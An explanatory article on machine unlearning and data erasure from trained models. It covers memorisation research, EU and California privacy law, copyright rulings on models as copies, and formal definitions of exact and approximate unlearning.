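# Machine unlearning as a compliance requirement: removing a training example's influence from a deployed model and verifying the removal

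## What one training example leaves in a model

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects specified training data, preferably with less computation than retraining the whole model. Researchers working on support vector machines, a type of classifier, studied the problem more than twenty years ago as "decremental learning". Policymakers have also been interested since about 2016, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a model trained on those data may still reflect them after the records are deleted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that machine-learning researchers commonly read this right as covering trained models, though the law has not settled the question.

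### A model with one number

A very simple model might store only the mean of four people's values. If the values are 40, 42, 44 and 114, it stores 60. When the fourth person asks for deletion, the provider (the organisation that holds the model) erases the 114 from its database. The model still stores 60, because the mean was computed once from all four values and does not update when the database changes.

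Unlearning the 114 means changing the mean from 60 to 42, the mean of the other three values. Here the provider can multiply 60 by four to get 240, subtract 114 to get 126, and divide by three to get 42. This requires knowing the count and the deleted value. If the provider has already erased the 114 and kept no copy, it must average the three remaining values again. If those are gone too, it can't calculate the new mean.

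The forget set is the data whose influence has to be removed, in this example the single value 114. The retain set is everything else, here 40, 42 and 44. The retrained reference model is the model that training from scratch on the retain set would have produced, here the one holding 42. It is the usual standard for judging an unlearning method. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) uses A(D) for the model that a training algorithm A produces from a dataset D, and describes an unlearning algorithm as one that starts from that model and tries to remove the forget set's influence. A formal definition has to specify how close to the reference is close enough. Comparing against the reference is also awkward in practice, because a provider that already had that model would simply use it.

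### How training moves the weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit feeds the next. Large language models have billions of weights, which start out random. For each small batch of examples, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error (the gradient), and moves the weight a little that way. The program never writes an example into a field that someone could later blank out. The finished network runs without its training set, so erasing one record from that set, or all of them, doesn't change the weights.

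The one-number model can be trained the same way, by starting the number at 0 and moving it halfway towards each value in turn. (Much smaller steps and many passes would bring it close to 60, but big steps make the effect easier to see.) In the order 40, 42, 44, 114, the number moves to 20, 31, 37.5 and 75.75. If 114 comes first, it moves to 57, 48.5, 45.25 and 44.625. Without 114, it ends at 37.5. So 114 adds 38.25 to the result when it comes last, but only 7.125 when it comes first.

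A log of the updates is only of limited help. When the 114 came first, its own step added 57. Subtracting 57 from the final 44.625 gives −12.375, far from the 37.5 that training without the 114 produces, because each of the three later steps started from a number that the 114 had already shifted. With one weight and a fixed rule, we can still work out the right correction, since every later step halves what is left of the 57, but a deep network has no such shortcut.

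*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives four reasons why removal is hard, and the first is this dependence of each update on all earlier ones. Second, training is random because the program draws its batches at random, reorders them on every pass, and often runs on parallel processors whose timing varies, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Third, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, which makes it difficult to tie any one setting to any one example. Fourth, nobody has an efficient way to calculate how a given example changed the weights of a deep network. The best-known estimates, influence functions, need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak's 2024 report for the board of EU data protection authorities, repeats the list.

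*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence that training order matters in large models as well. The team trained language models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The change in the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders, and forgetting was generally slowest when the dataset to be forgotten had come last. The unlearning procedures used only the forget set, so the result does not cover methods that also use the retain set or that prepare for deletion during training.

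A single training example's contribution is usually thought to be spread widely through a model. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). Text that a model can recite is a partial exception. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that changing a small set of highly influential weights, mostly in the lower layers, was enough to stop the final model reproducing memorised passages. This does not show that a passage's other effects on the model depend on the same weights.

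### Influence and memorisation

The influence of an example is the difference its presence made to the model. The influence of the 114 is 18, because the mean is 60 with it and 42 without it. Ordinary values have influence too. Removing the 44 instead would raise the mean from 60 to about 65.3. Memorisation is narrower than influence, and means that the weights store information specific to an example, sometimes enough to reproduce it. The 114 has a large effect on the mean, but someone could recover it from the mean only if they also knew the count and the other three values. By contrast, some support vector machines store certain training examples outright among their parameters.

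Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to separate memorisation from generalisation in language models. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power 100?" may have memorised that line or may be able to calculate the answer. They therefore counted the bits a model saves in encoding a text, beyond what general knowledge of the language would save. Using models of at most 20 million weights, they estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If this holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text might run to 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Most examples could then leave only a faint trace, and it matters for a deletion request which ones leave more.

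Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. It looks for signs such as an unusually low error on that example. The strongest versions compare the model with others trained with and without the example. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran these versions at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

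Repeating a text in the training data has the clearest effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data into which they had inserted chosen texts from 0 to 256 times each. They assigned the counts at random, so differences between the texts cannot explain the result. The table shows how well a simple membership test works on their largest model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word pieces). The score is the chance that the test ranks an inserted text above one that was left out, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

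| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A biography that appeared once is almost undetectable by this test, while one that appeared 64 times is easy to detect. The same number of copies left weaker traces in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. Timing also mattered, as it did for the 114. Smaller models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training did not retain them, while those that saw them in the last quarter memorised more than models that saw them throughout. A model trained on varied paraphrases of the biographies still produced personal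 details, so a forget set that lists one document may omit most of the text from which the model learned about a person.

Rare examples are the other group at risk. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data and found that texts with more uncommon words were memorised more, which fits the intuition that the 114 moves the mean further than the 44 does. <br>

Language models reproduce both rare and repeated training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of 50 tokens or more that the language model Comma copied word for word from its training data without a prompt. The opening of the passage occurred at least 100 times in the data in 40% of cases and exactly once in 18%.

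Eichin and colleagues suggest why some passages need so many repetitions to be memorised. For passages that occurred more than five times, updates from the rest of the training data tended to push the weights the other way, so repetition had to keep restoring what those updates erased. Memorised passages with five occurrences or fewer lay in directions in weight space that other updates mostly left unchanged. If this is right, a single unusual record can persist because nothing else in the data resembles it.

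All this seems to conflict with OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which states that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". The statement is fair as a description of the format, since the weights contain no file of sentences, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether a model can reproduce a particular sentence.

### Where the data can sit

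Besides the weights, a person's data may remain in the training set and its backups, where deleting it is an ordinary database operation. Many products also attach a search index to the model. The system looks up documents in the index and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. A name in an answer may come from that index, in which case deleting the document solves the problem without changing the weights. CNIL warns that people can easily confuse data from the index with data from the weights, and that the index may belong to a different organisation from the one that built the model.

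Conversation logs are another store, and they can be used to improve other models. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that conversations flagged by its safety classifiers may still be used to improve its internal trust and safety models, even if the user has opted out of general training. Copies also exist downstream, in datasets passed to other developers and in earlier versions of the model that customers already have. CNIL recommends that providers encourage recipients to delete or replace old versions, and that licences for shared datasets require anyone who reuses them to make the same deletions. This will be hard to enforce for a provider that has put its weights online for anyone to download.

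### Four ways to respond

A provider can respond to a request by retraining, which means removing the forget set from the training data and training a new model on the rest. In the example, this means averaging 40, 42 and 44. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective answer and accepts that a provider may do it periodically, handling several requests together. Retraining can be very expensive because the provider starts again from scratch. The *Hubble* research models, which are tiny by commercial standards, took about 200,000 hours of processor time in all. Shrishak points out that the provider must also still have the training set.

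Even after a record's influence is perfectly removed, a model may still output the data in it. Suppose the model now holds 42, the mean of 40, 42 and 44, and the person whose value is 42 also asks for deletion. The mean of 40 and 44 is still 42, so the new model outputs that person's exact value without any influence from their record. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained on many other phone numbers may still generate one that its makers removed.

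Unlearning, the second possibility, changes the existing model, as the subtraction changed 60 to 42. For a neural network, the term covers methods ranging from procedures that match retraining exactly to weight adjustments with no proven guarantees.

An output filter leaves the weights alone and blocks or edits the model's answers. The model still holds 60, but the user sees something else or nothing. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that people can ask for verifiable personal data to be removed from model outputs. This promise does not extend to the weights. Anthropic likewise asks people who complain about their data in a response to send the prompt, screenshots or web addresses, and says it has limited means of finding one person's information in its training data. A filtering system must also keep enough information to recognise what it is supposed to withhold.

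Under the last option, prospective exclusion, the provider deletes the record and keeps it out of all future training, but leaves existing models unchanged and in service until models trained without the record replace them. Anthropic's opt-out for consumer chats works this way. Once a user switches the setting off, Anthropic stops using that user's chats in future training runs, but doesn't remove them from models already trained or training runs already under way.

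## When the law requires removal from the model itself

Excluding data from future training is easy for a provider but leaves the existing model unchanged. Whether that is lawful in the EU depends on whether the person has a ground for erasure and whether the model contains their data. Copyright raises a similar question, because a rights holder has a much stronger claim to removal if the weights count as a copy of the work.

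### Grounds for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their personal data erased in six situations. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For training data, the controller is normally the model's provider. A person can ask for erasure when the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose, when the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, when the person successfully objects to the processing, when the processing was unlawful, when another law requires erasure, or when an online service collected the data from a child.

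Most people whose data end up in a language model never consented to it, so they have no consent to withdraw. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, expects consent to be unworkable for scraped data. According to the EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), private developers often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. To use this legal basis, a developer must have a lawful interest and a real need for the data, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's.

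When a controller relies on legitimate interest, people can object under Article 21 for reasons connected with their own situation. The controller must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure, probably the most important one for scraped data.

Article 17 lets a controller refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. Cost and technical difficulty are not among these exceptions, so a provider that finds removal too expensive has to argue that elsewhere, most naturally in the weighing of interests that follows an objection. It is much less clear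 where a provider could argue this if the processing was unlawful from the start, because that ground for erasure involves no weighing.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

The GDPR covers only information about an identified or identifiable person, so nobody has a right under it to have anything erased from an anonymous model. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models in general are anonymous, because they store word fragments and the statistical relations between them. On that view, people can exercise their rights over the training data and a product's answers, but not over the weights.

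Two months later, Ireland's authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model may or may not be, so authorities have to examine each one.

In the board's view, a model built to supply personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. An example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Models built for other purposes may still have personal data "absorbed" in their weights, and someone may be able to recover it even if what remains looks nothing like the original record. The board considers that information in any format can relate to a person, even if only software can read it and even if the details that come out are incorrect statistical guesses.

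A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training set, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need stronger resistance to extraction than one available only to a company's own employees. Output filters help only against queries, not against extraction by someone who has the weights.

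The likelihood of identification can be insignificant without being zero. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another consultation draft, adopt the EU courts' explanation of the term. The likelihood may be insignificant because identification is impossible, because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or because the law forbids it and people can be expected to obey. A ban in a contract does not count as a ban in law, so a provider that publishes its weights can't make the model anonymous just by forbidding extraction in the licence. The board also expects re-identification to become easier over time, and data that were once anonymous then become personal again. A provider could therefore acquire erasure duties without changing its model.

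Many large language models will probably fail this test. CNIL considers that models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

A model fails the test if information about even one person can be recovered from it, so failing doesn't settle an individual erasure request. The model may fall under the GDPR because it has memorised a politician's career, yet contain nothing recoverable about the private citizen who is asking for erasure.

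The anonymisation guidelines contain a method that could separate the two. Suppose someone can infer a fact about John Smith from published statistics. To test whether the inference depends on his records, one can produce the statistics twice, once from the full dataset and once without his records. If the inference works equally well both times, it rests on knowledge about the general population, but if it works only when his records are included, the statistics relate to him.

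This is the same comparison with a retrained reference model, and the board writes A(D) for the output, as machine-learning researchers do. In the four-value example, someone with the right background knowledge can recover the fourth person's value, 114, from the stored mean of 60 but not from 42, the mean of the other three values, so the 60 relates to the fourth person. One of those three people has a value of 42, and removing that person's record leaves the mean at 42. An outsider who guesses that this person is average therefore does not draw on that record.

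The board wrote these guidelines about anonymised data in general, but in Opinion 28/2024 it told authorities to use its current anonymisation guidance when they assess models. The practical difficulty is that, for a large language model, training the second version would cost as much as granting the request. But the draft allows for other evidence, such as tracing how the inference arises or showing that general knowledge would have been enough to draw it.

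The European Data Protection Board considers that if a provider trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to operating the model, and the original breach should not affect its later use. Providers therefore have a reason to want unlearning to work even if no individual ever asks for it.

### CNIL's guidance for providers

CNIL's January 2026 guidance explains in more detail what a provider should do when a request arrives. CNIL accepts that a provider generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. If the provider still has the training data, it can search the data for the person and test whether the model reproduces what the search finds. If it no longer has the data, it has to work from the types of data it used. CNIL recommends that developers of generative models keep a procedure for this, such as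 a list of carefully chosen prompts. They may also ask the person for prompts that make the model output the data. If the tests find nothing but cannot exclude memorisation, the provider should tell the person so.

This puts much of the work on the person making the request, who may not know what the model was trained on and can usually reach it only through a filtered product. CNIL also says that a provider unable to identify people in its training data need not keep those data just to answer requests or to retrain. That is consistent with the GDPR's data minimisation principle, but a provider that has deleted its training set can no longer use it to retrain the model, and CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy.

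The provider has one month to respond to a request. It can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, as long as it informs the person, and the amount of retraining needed can justify the extension. Three months is still a short time to retrain a large model. If no retraining run is planned or possible in that time, CNIL accepts output filters until the next run. It also accepts filters as a permanent solution where retraining would be disproportionate, if the provider shows that they are effective and that users can't get around them. The evidence on how often filters meet that condition is mixed at best.

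Proportionality also decides whether the provider must act. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the provider's freedom to conduct a business. Harm includes false statements, such as output that describes a living person as dead or wrongly attributes a crime to someone. On the provider's side, CNIL counts the money, staff and computation that compliance would require, as well as its environmental impact.

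In one example of this weighing, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what offices certain public figures hold, and one of those figures asks to be erased from it. Retraining would be very expensive, and CNIL says the provider may in principle refuse. In another example, a company has trained a model on real insurance cases to help insurers. The model is not anonymous, because anonymity would have made it perform worse. A claimant who had not objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model reveal the claim's financial settlement. The provider must in principle propose a solution.

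These cases differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about how much cost matters on its own. The politician's data are public and accurate, while the claimant's are private and have been shown to leak. The language model is presumably far more expensive to retrain than the insurance model. The politician might lose regardless of cost, because Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of information. CNIL says only that the company must offer something, not that it must retrain the insurance model.

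Neither example covers what may be the hardest common case, a private person whose address or illness appears on a few scraped pages and occasionally in a very large model's output. CNIL's criteria seem to support using a filter, since the data are sensitive and retraining is expensive, but it would have been useful if the authority had said so.

The legal basis for considering cost is also narrower than the guidance suggests. CNIL describes the right to erasure as essentially following from the right to object, and objection involves weighing "legitimate and compelling" reasons. This is accurate for most requests about scraped data, but not when a person asks for erasure because the provider had no right to process the data in the first place. CNIL gives an example in its discussion of training datasets, where someone points out that a dataset contains sensitive information about them that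 no exception allows the controller to hold.

CNIL warns providers that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if unlearning or the techniques for finding people in models improve. A provider that refused a request in 2026 because removal was impossible therefore can't treat that refusal as final.

### The case for prospective exclusion

Companies commonly do less than CNIL describes, according to Kota, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Privacy teams answer erasure requests with prospective exclusion, which also keeps the person's data out of later fine-tuning and feedback. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, considers this the most honest answer available rather than an evasion.

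Kota's argument applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and an evaluation has already shown that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. Under those conditions, Kota argues, the person's influence is so diluted across billions of weights that retraining would hardly improve their privacy. If any condition fails, a planned refresh of the model becomes an option again. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the position.

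Excluding a record from the next training set has an advantage over unlearning as a compliance measure, because a provider can guarantee the exclusion and let an auditor check it. Kota does not consider unlearning reliable or verifiable enough to depend on. The *Hubble* results for texts that appeared only once also give some support to the point about dilution.

The rest of the training data dilutes a typical record's influence, but repeated or unusual records can leave stronger traces. A person whose details are on dozens of web pages can't assume that they have been diluted. Much therefore depends on how the model is tested for such traces. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB cautions that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

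The evaluation condition also effectively reduces the argument to an estimate of how rarely models retain an individual's data. If the model holds nothing recoverable about the person, Article 17 arguably gives them nothing to erase from it, and the provider does not need a special theory about exclusion. If the model does hold such data, keeping the record out of the next model does not erase it from this one. The estimate may be good for most people, but those for whom it is wrong are offered only the possibility of a later refresh.

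The condition about single requests is harder to defend, because almost every erasure request comes from a single person. A provider with ten thousand requests could refuse each one by arguing that retraining for one individual is excessive, although one training run would deal with them all. CNIL's suggestion of periodic retraining avoids this problem. Kota's planned refresh might have much the same effect if the provider set a date for it and then withdrew the old model. Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay, and exclusion alone doesn't limit how long the old model stays in service.

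In Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stay in the weights and the filter only hides them. That seems too strong if the harm lies mostly in disclosure, since a working filter does protect people from ordinary users, but it is correct about anyone who obtains the weights. The firm was commenting on the EDPB's scraping guidelines, not on Kota, but its objection applies more strongly to exclusion, which doesn't even hide the data.

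### The EDPB's scraping draft

The scraping guidelines, which the EDPB adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026, focus on what developers should do before training. The board says that with current technology personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model, and counts this among the main consequences of scraping for the people concerned. It suggests that developers offer a right to object in advance, which goes beyond what Article 21 requires, and keep an opt-out list where people can identify themselves on particular websites before collection begins. This would help people who know about the scraper in time, but the board concedes that scraping often happens without people's knowledge.

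The draft is more specific about "special categories" of data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing these unless an exception applies. Anyone who scrapes the web at scale will collect some of them, which on a strict reading would make all of the scraping unlawful. To avoid this result, the board relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about search engines. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and in practice only once a person asks for a result to be removed.

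The board would allow AI developers similar latitude if the sensitive data are incidental, if the developer could not reliably have detected them beforehand, and if the processing resembles a search engine's. In return, the developer must filter its sources before collection. It must delete sensitive data from the dataset as soon as it finds them, or when a person makes a plausible request. It must also test the model against extraction, filter the outputs, and keep monitoring them after release. If sensitive data still appear in an answer, the developer should block them immediately, for example with a stronger filter. The board considers unlearning an option only "in the longer term", and says it may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can ever guarantee the deletion of specific data.

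The EDPB's draft requires deletion from the dataset and suppression of the output now, and may later require removal from the weights. Privacy World sees a flaw in the comparison with search engines. The Court could be flexible because a search engine can undo the harm to one individual by removing the link, and that person can check the removal. A model's provider cannot do that. If the analogy fails, incidental sensitive data in a model would have no clear legal footing, which is presumably partly why the EU's legislators have taken up the same problem. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and may still change it.

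### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act are already in force, but those to the GDPR are not. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on data protection. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission, so everything in the current drafts can still change.

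The Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data. Under this exception, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, developers should avoid collecting such data, erase any they find, and, where erasure would take disproportionate effort, keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The Council narrowed this exception during the negotiations. In the mid-2026 version that ztfr.eu describes, it covers only data that remain in the dataset incidentally. A developer may skip erasure only if it is impossible or manifestly disproportionate, and must then regularly check that its safeguards work and document the results throughout the system's life. KIberblick gives a shorter but consistent account of the October text, in which a company that finds sensitive data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs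 and away from others.

The rule would provide for output filters in the statute, whereas regulators now only tolerate them. Neither account explains what counts as impossible. Retraining a model without a particular record is nearly always possible, at a cost, so much would depend on whether "manifestly disproportionate" stays in the text after negotiations and how regulators interpret it. Oddly, the rule would give a provider an explicit fallback for a stray medical record, but for a stray phone number the provider would have only the kind of weighing that CNIL describes.

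Another new article, 88bis in the Council's text, would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. This would make it harder for people seeking erasure to argue that the training was unlawful, which is both a ground under Article 17 and the first of Kota's conditions. How much harder is disputed. KIberblick interprets the article as leaving the balancing test in place, while the campaign group noyb interprets it as a general permission under which the companies' interests would automatically prevail. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans".

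The right to object may also have become weaker between the Commission's version and the Council's. According to ztfr.eu, the Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object to AI processing, so a provider could not have refused by citing compelling grounds. noyb says the safeguards in the Council's version refer to existing duties, including the conditional right in Article 21. Even an unconditional right would not have settled what happens to a model that has already learned from the data.

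The Commission proposed a change that could have mattered more: amending the definition of personal data, on which the whole question of anonymous models depends. The Council decided to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB's test for models would therefore remain in place if the Council's position prevails.

### California

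California's legislature has addressed the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A company therefore can't refuse a Californian's deletion request on the ground that a model contains only numbers.

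The Act's deletion right is narrower than the GDPR's. It applies to personal information that a business has collected from the consumer, and the Act's definition of personal information excludes most lawfully public information. A person will therefore usually have no claim over old blog posts that a developer scraped from the open web, but may have one over chatbot conversations used in training, subject to exceptions that include some internal uses the consumer would reasonably expect. The GDPR plainly covers scraped data, and the dispute in Europe is about whether the model contains that data.

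A separate California law, the Delete Act, covers some information that people did not provide themselves. From August 2026, it requires registered data brokers to process deletion requests sent through a single state platform. The law applies to businesses that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so it does not cover most model providers unless they also sell such data.

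California gives a business 45 days to respond, which can be extended once by another 45. The Act's regulations allow it to comply by erasing, de-identifying or aggregating the information. None of these rules specifies how to do that to a model's weights. A provider might argue that its model is already an aggregate of millions of people's data, but that argument looks weak if the model can output one person's details. Because the phrase "capable of outputting" refers to systems, a provider could also claim that a system with a good filter no longer meets that description. Under the EDPB's test, it would still have to deal with extraction from the weights.

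### Whether memorised works are copies

A songwriter or photographer has no general right to have a work removed from a model. They must show infringement, which in these cases usually means an unauthorised copy. Training involves copying works into a dataset, but those copies are separate from the model, and in some countries an exception permits them. If the weights contain a copy, the infringement lasts as long as the model does, even if the developer deletes the dataset or filters the model's outputs.

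In November 2025, two courts reached different results within a week of each other on whether a model can itself contain a copy of a work it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs whose rights are managed by GEMA, a collecting society. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in recognisable form in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised them, since texts of that length and complexity would not come out by chance. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training data and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. The court held that this made no difference, because EU law protects authors against reproduction "in any form", and a lyric spread over the weights as probability values is still a reproduction if someone can make it perceptible again by technical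 means.

Germany's exception for text and data mining allows people to copy works in order to analyse them automatically. The Munich court accepted that this can cover preparing a training dataset. It held that the exception does not cover keeping whole works in the finished model, because that goes beyond analysis and affects the author's ability to exploit the work. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics that appeared in answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

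In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the trial, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it does not store the photographs and never has, even though Stability had exposed it to infringing copies during training. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

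These judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court was shown recognisable lyrics and inferred that the model contained them, while the London court found no stored works. Both results fit the effect of repetition on memorisation, since a famous song's lyrics appear on many websites, while an ordinary stock photograph is more likely to leave only a faint trace. The courts do differ on the law, since the English judge was interpreting a provision on dealing in infringing copies and the German court was interpreting the basic right of reproduction. It is unclear how the English judge would have decided if Getty had shown that the model could reproduce particular pictures on request.

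American authorities have leaned towards the same distinction. In *Andersen v Stability AI*, a federal judge in California declined in August 2024 to dismiss the artists' claim that the model itself contains copies of their works, leaving the claim to be decided on the evidence. The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that a model's weights may infringe the right of reproduction where the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. Within the EU, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice in 2025, in *Like Company v Google*, whether training a language model amounts to reproduction. The answer binds the courts in Munich but not the one in London.

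If the Munich court is right, the rights holder's claim is stronger than a typical GDPR request, because the judgment leaves no room for CNIL's weighing of cost. But it is also narrower, because copyright protects the wording of a song and not the information in it. A model that can no longer reproduce the lyric no longer contains a copy, even if it can still identify the song's author and subject. A GDPR request concerns the information itself, however it is worded, so the *Hubble* model that learned biographies from paraphrases would be a problem under data protection law even if it could not reproduce a single sentence of the originals.

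## What counts as forgotten

To remove someone's data from a model, a provider first needs to know what counts as removal. Researchers usually compare the resulting model with a reference model retrained without the data, which can't have been influenced by it. The comparison is easy for the mean of the four values, which is always 42 without the 114.

### Why one reference model is not enough

Neural networks have no single correct answer of this kind, because training programs shuffle their data and the order affects the result. In the one-number model that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in turn, the six possible orders of 40, 42 and 44 lead to 36, 36.25, 36.5, 37, 37.25 and 37.5. Each of these is a valid retrained model.

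Fixing the order of the training examples removes most of this variation, but not all. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and graphics processors choose that order using quick speed tests while the program runs. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated single training steps of a small image classifier. The resulting weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and about 10⁻⁷ on a different one.

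Small numerical differences grow as training continues. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, added up the same 1,024 gradients in 1,000 different orders and got 1,000 different sums. Baluta then continued training from pairs of these sums on the same data. The pairs started less than 10⁻¹³ apart, but after one pass through the data their weights differed by up to 0.002.

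Let R be the model that the training algorithm produces from the retain set, and let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces from the original model. Both are random, so unlearning is defined as exact if U and R have the same probability distribution. In the one-number example, the procedure must end at each of the six numbers with probability 1/6.

Ending at one of the six models is not enough. A provider could write a procedure that returns 37.5 if the deleted value was above 100 and 36 otherwise. Retraining could have produced either model, but anyone who knew the procedure could tell from the result whether the deleted value was above 100. Requiring the procedure to produce each model with the same probability as retraining prevents this, because the deleted value then cannot affect which model comes out.

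### Allowing a small difference

Exact unlearning of a large network generally means retraining at least part of it, so researchers also use a weaker definition with two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A procedure meets it if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. Here Pr means probability, over all the randomness in training and unlearning, and e is the constant 2.718. S can be any group of models, such as all those that complete a certain phone number correctly.

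The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If 20% of retrained models would complete the phone number correctly, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models would do so. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained can become at most 52.5% sure of either by examining it. With ε = 5 they could become up to 99.3% sure, so such a guarantee means little until the provider states ε. The definition is useful because it covers every test anyone could run on the model, including tests nobody has invented yet.

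The parameter δ allows rare failures, including complete ones. A provider could ignore one request in a thousand, chosen at random, and retrain fully for the others. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, although about ten people in ten thousand would have none of their data's influence removed. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of requests.

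Setting both parameters to zero gives exact unlearning. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* calls everything else "approximate", which groups procedures that have a mathematical proof with weight updates only intended to resemble retraining. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, call a procedure "certified" if it has a proven bound. Using "approximate" only for procedures without such a bound is clearer.

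Sarmasarkar and colleagues also allow the unlearning procedure U to be compared with a reference procedure other than the original training algorithm, as long as the reference works from the retain set. This makes proofs easier, but an auditor should ask which reference the provider used. At the extreme, a procedure that always sets every weight to zero passes perfectly, because a reference that does the same gives an identical result. The definition measures only forgetting, so the model's usefulness has to be checked separately.

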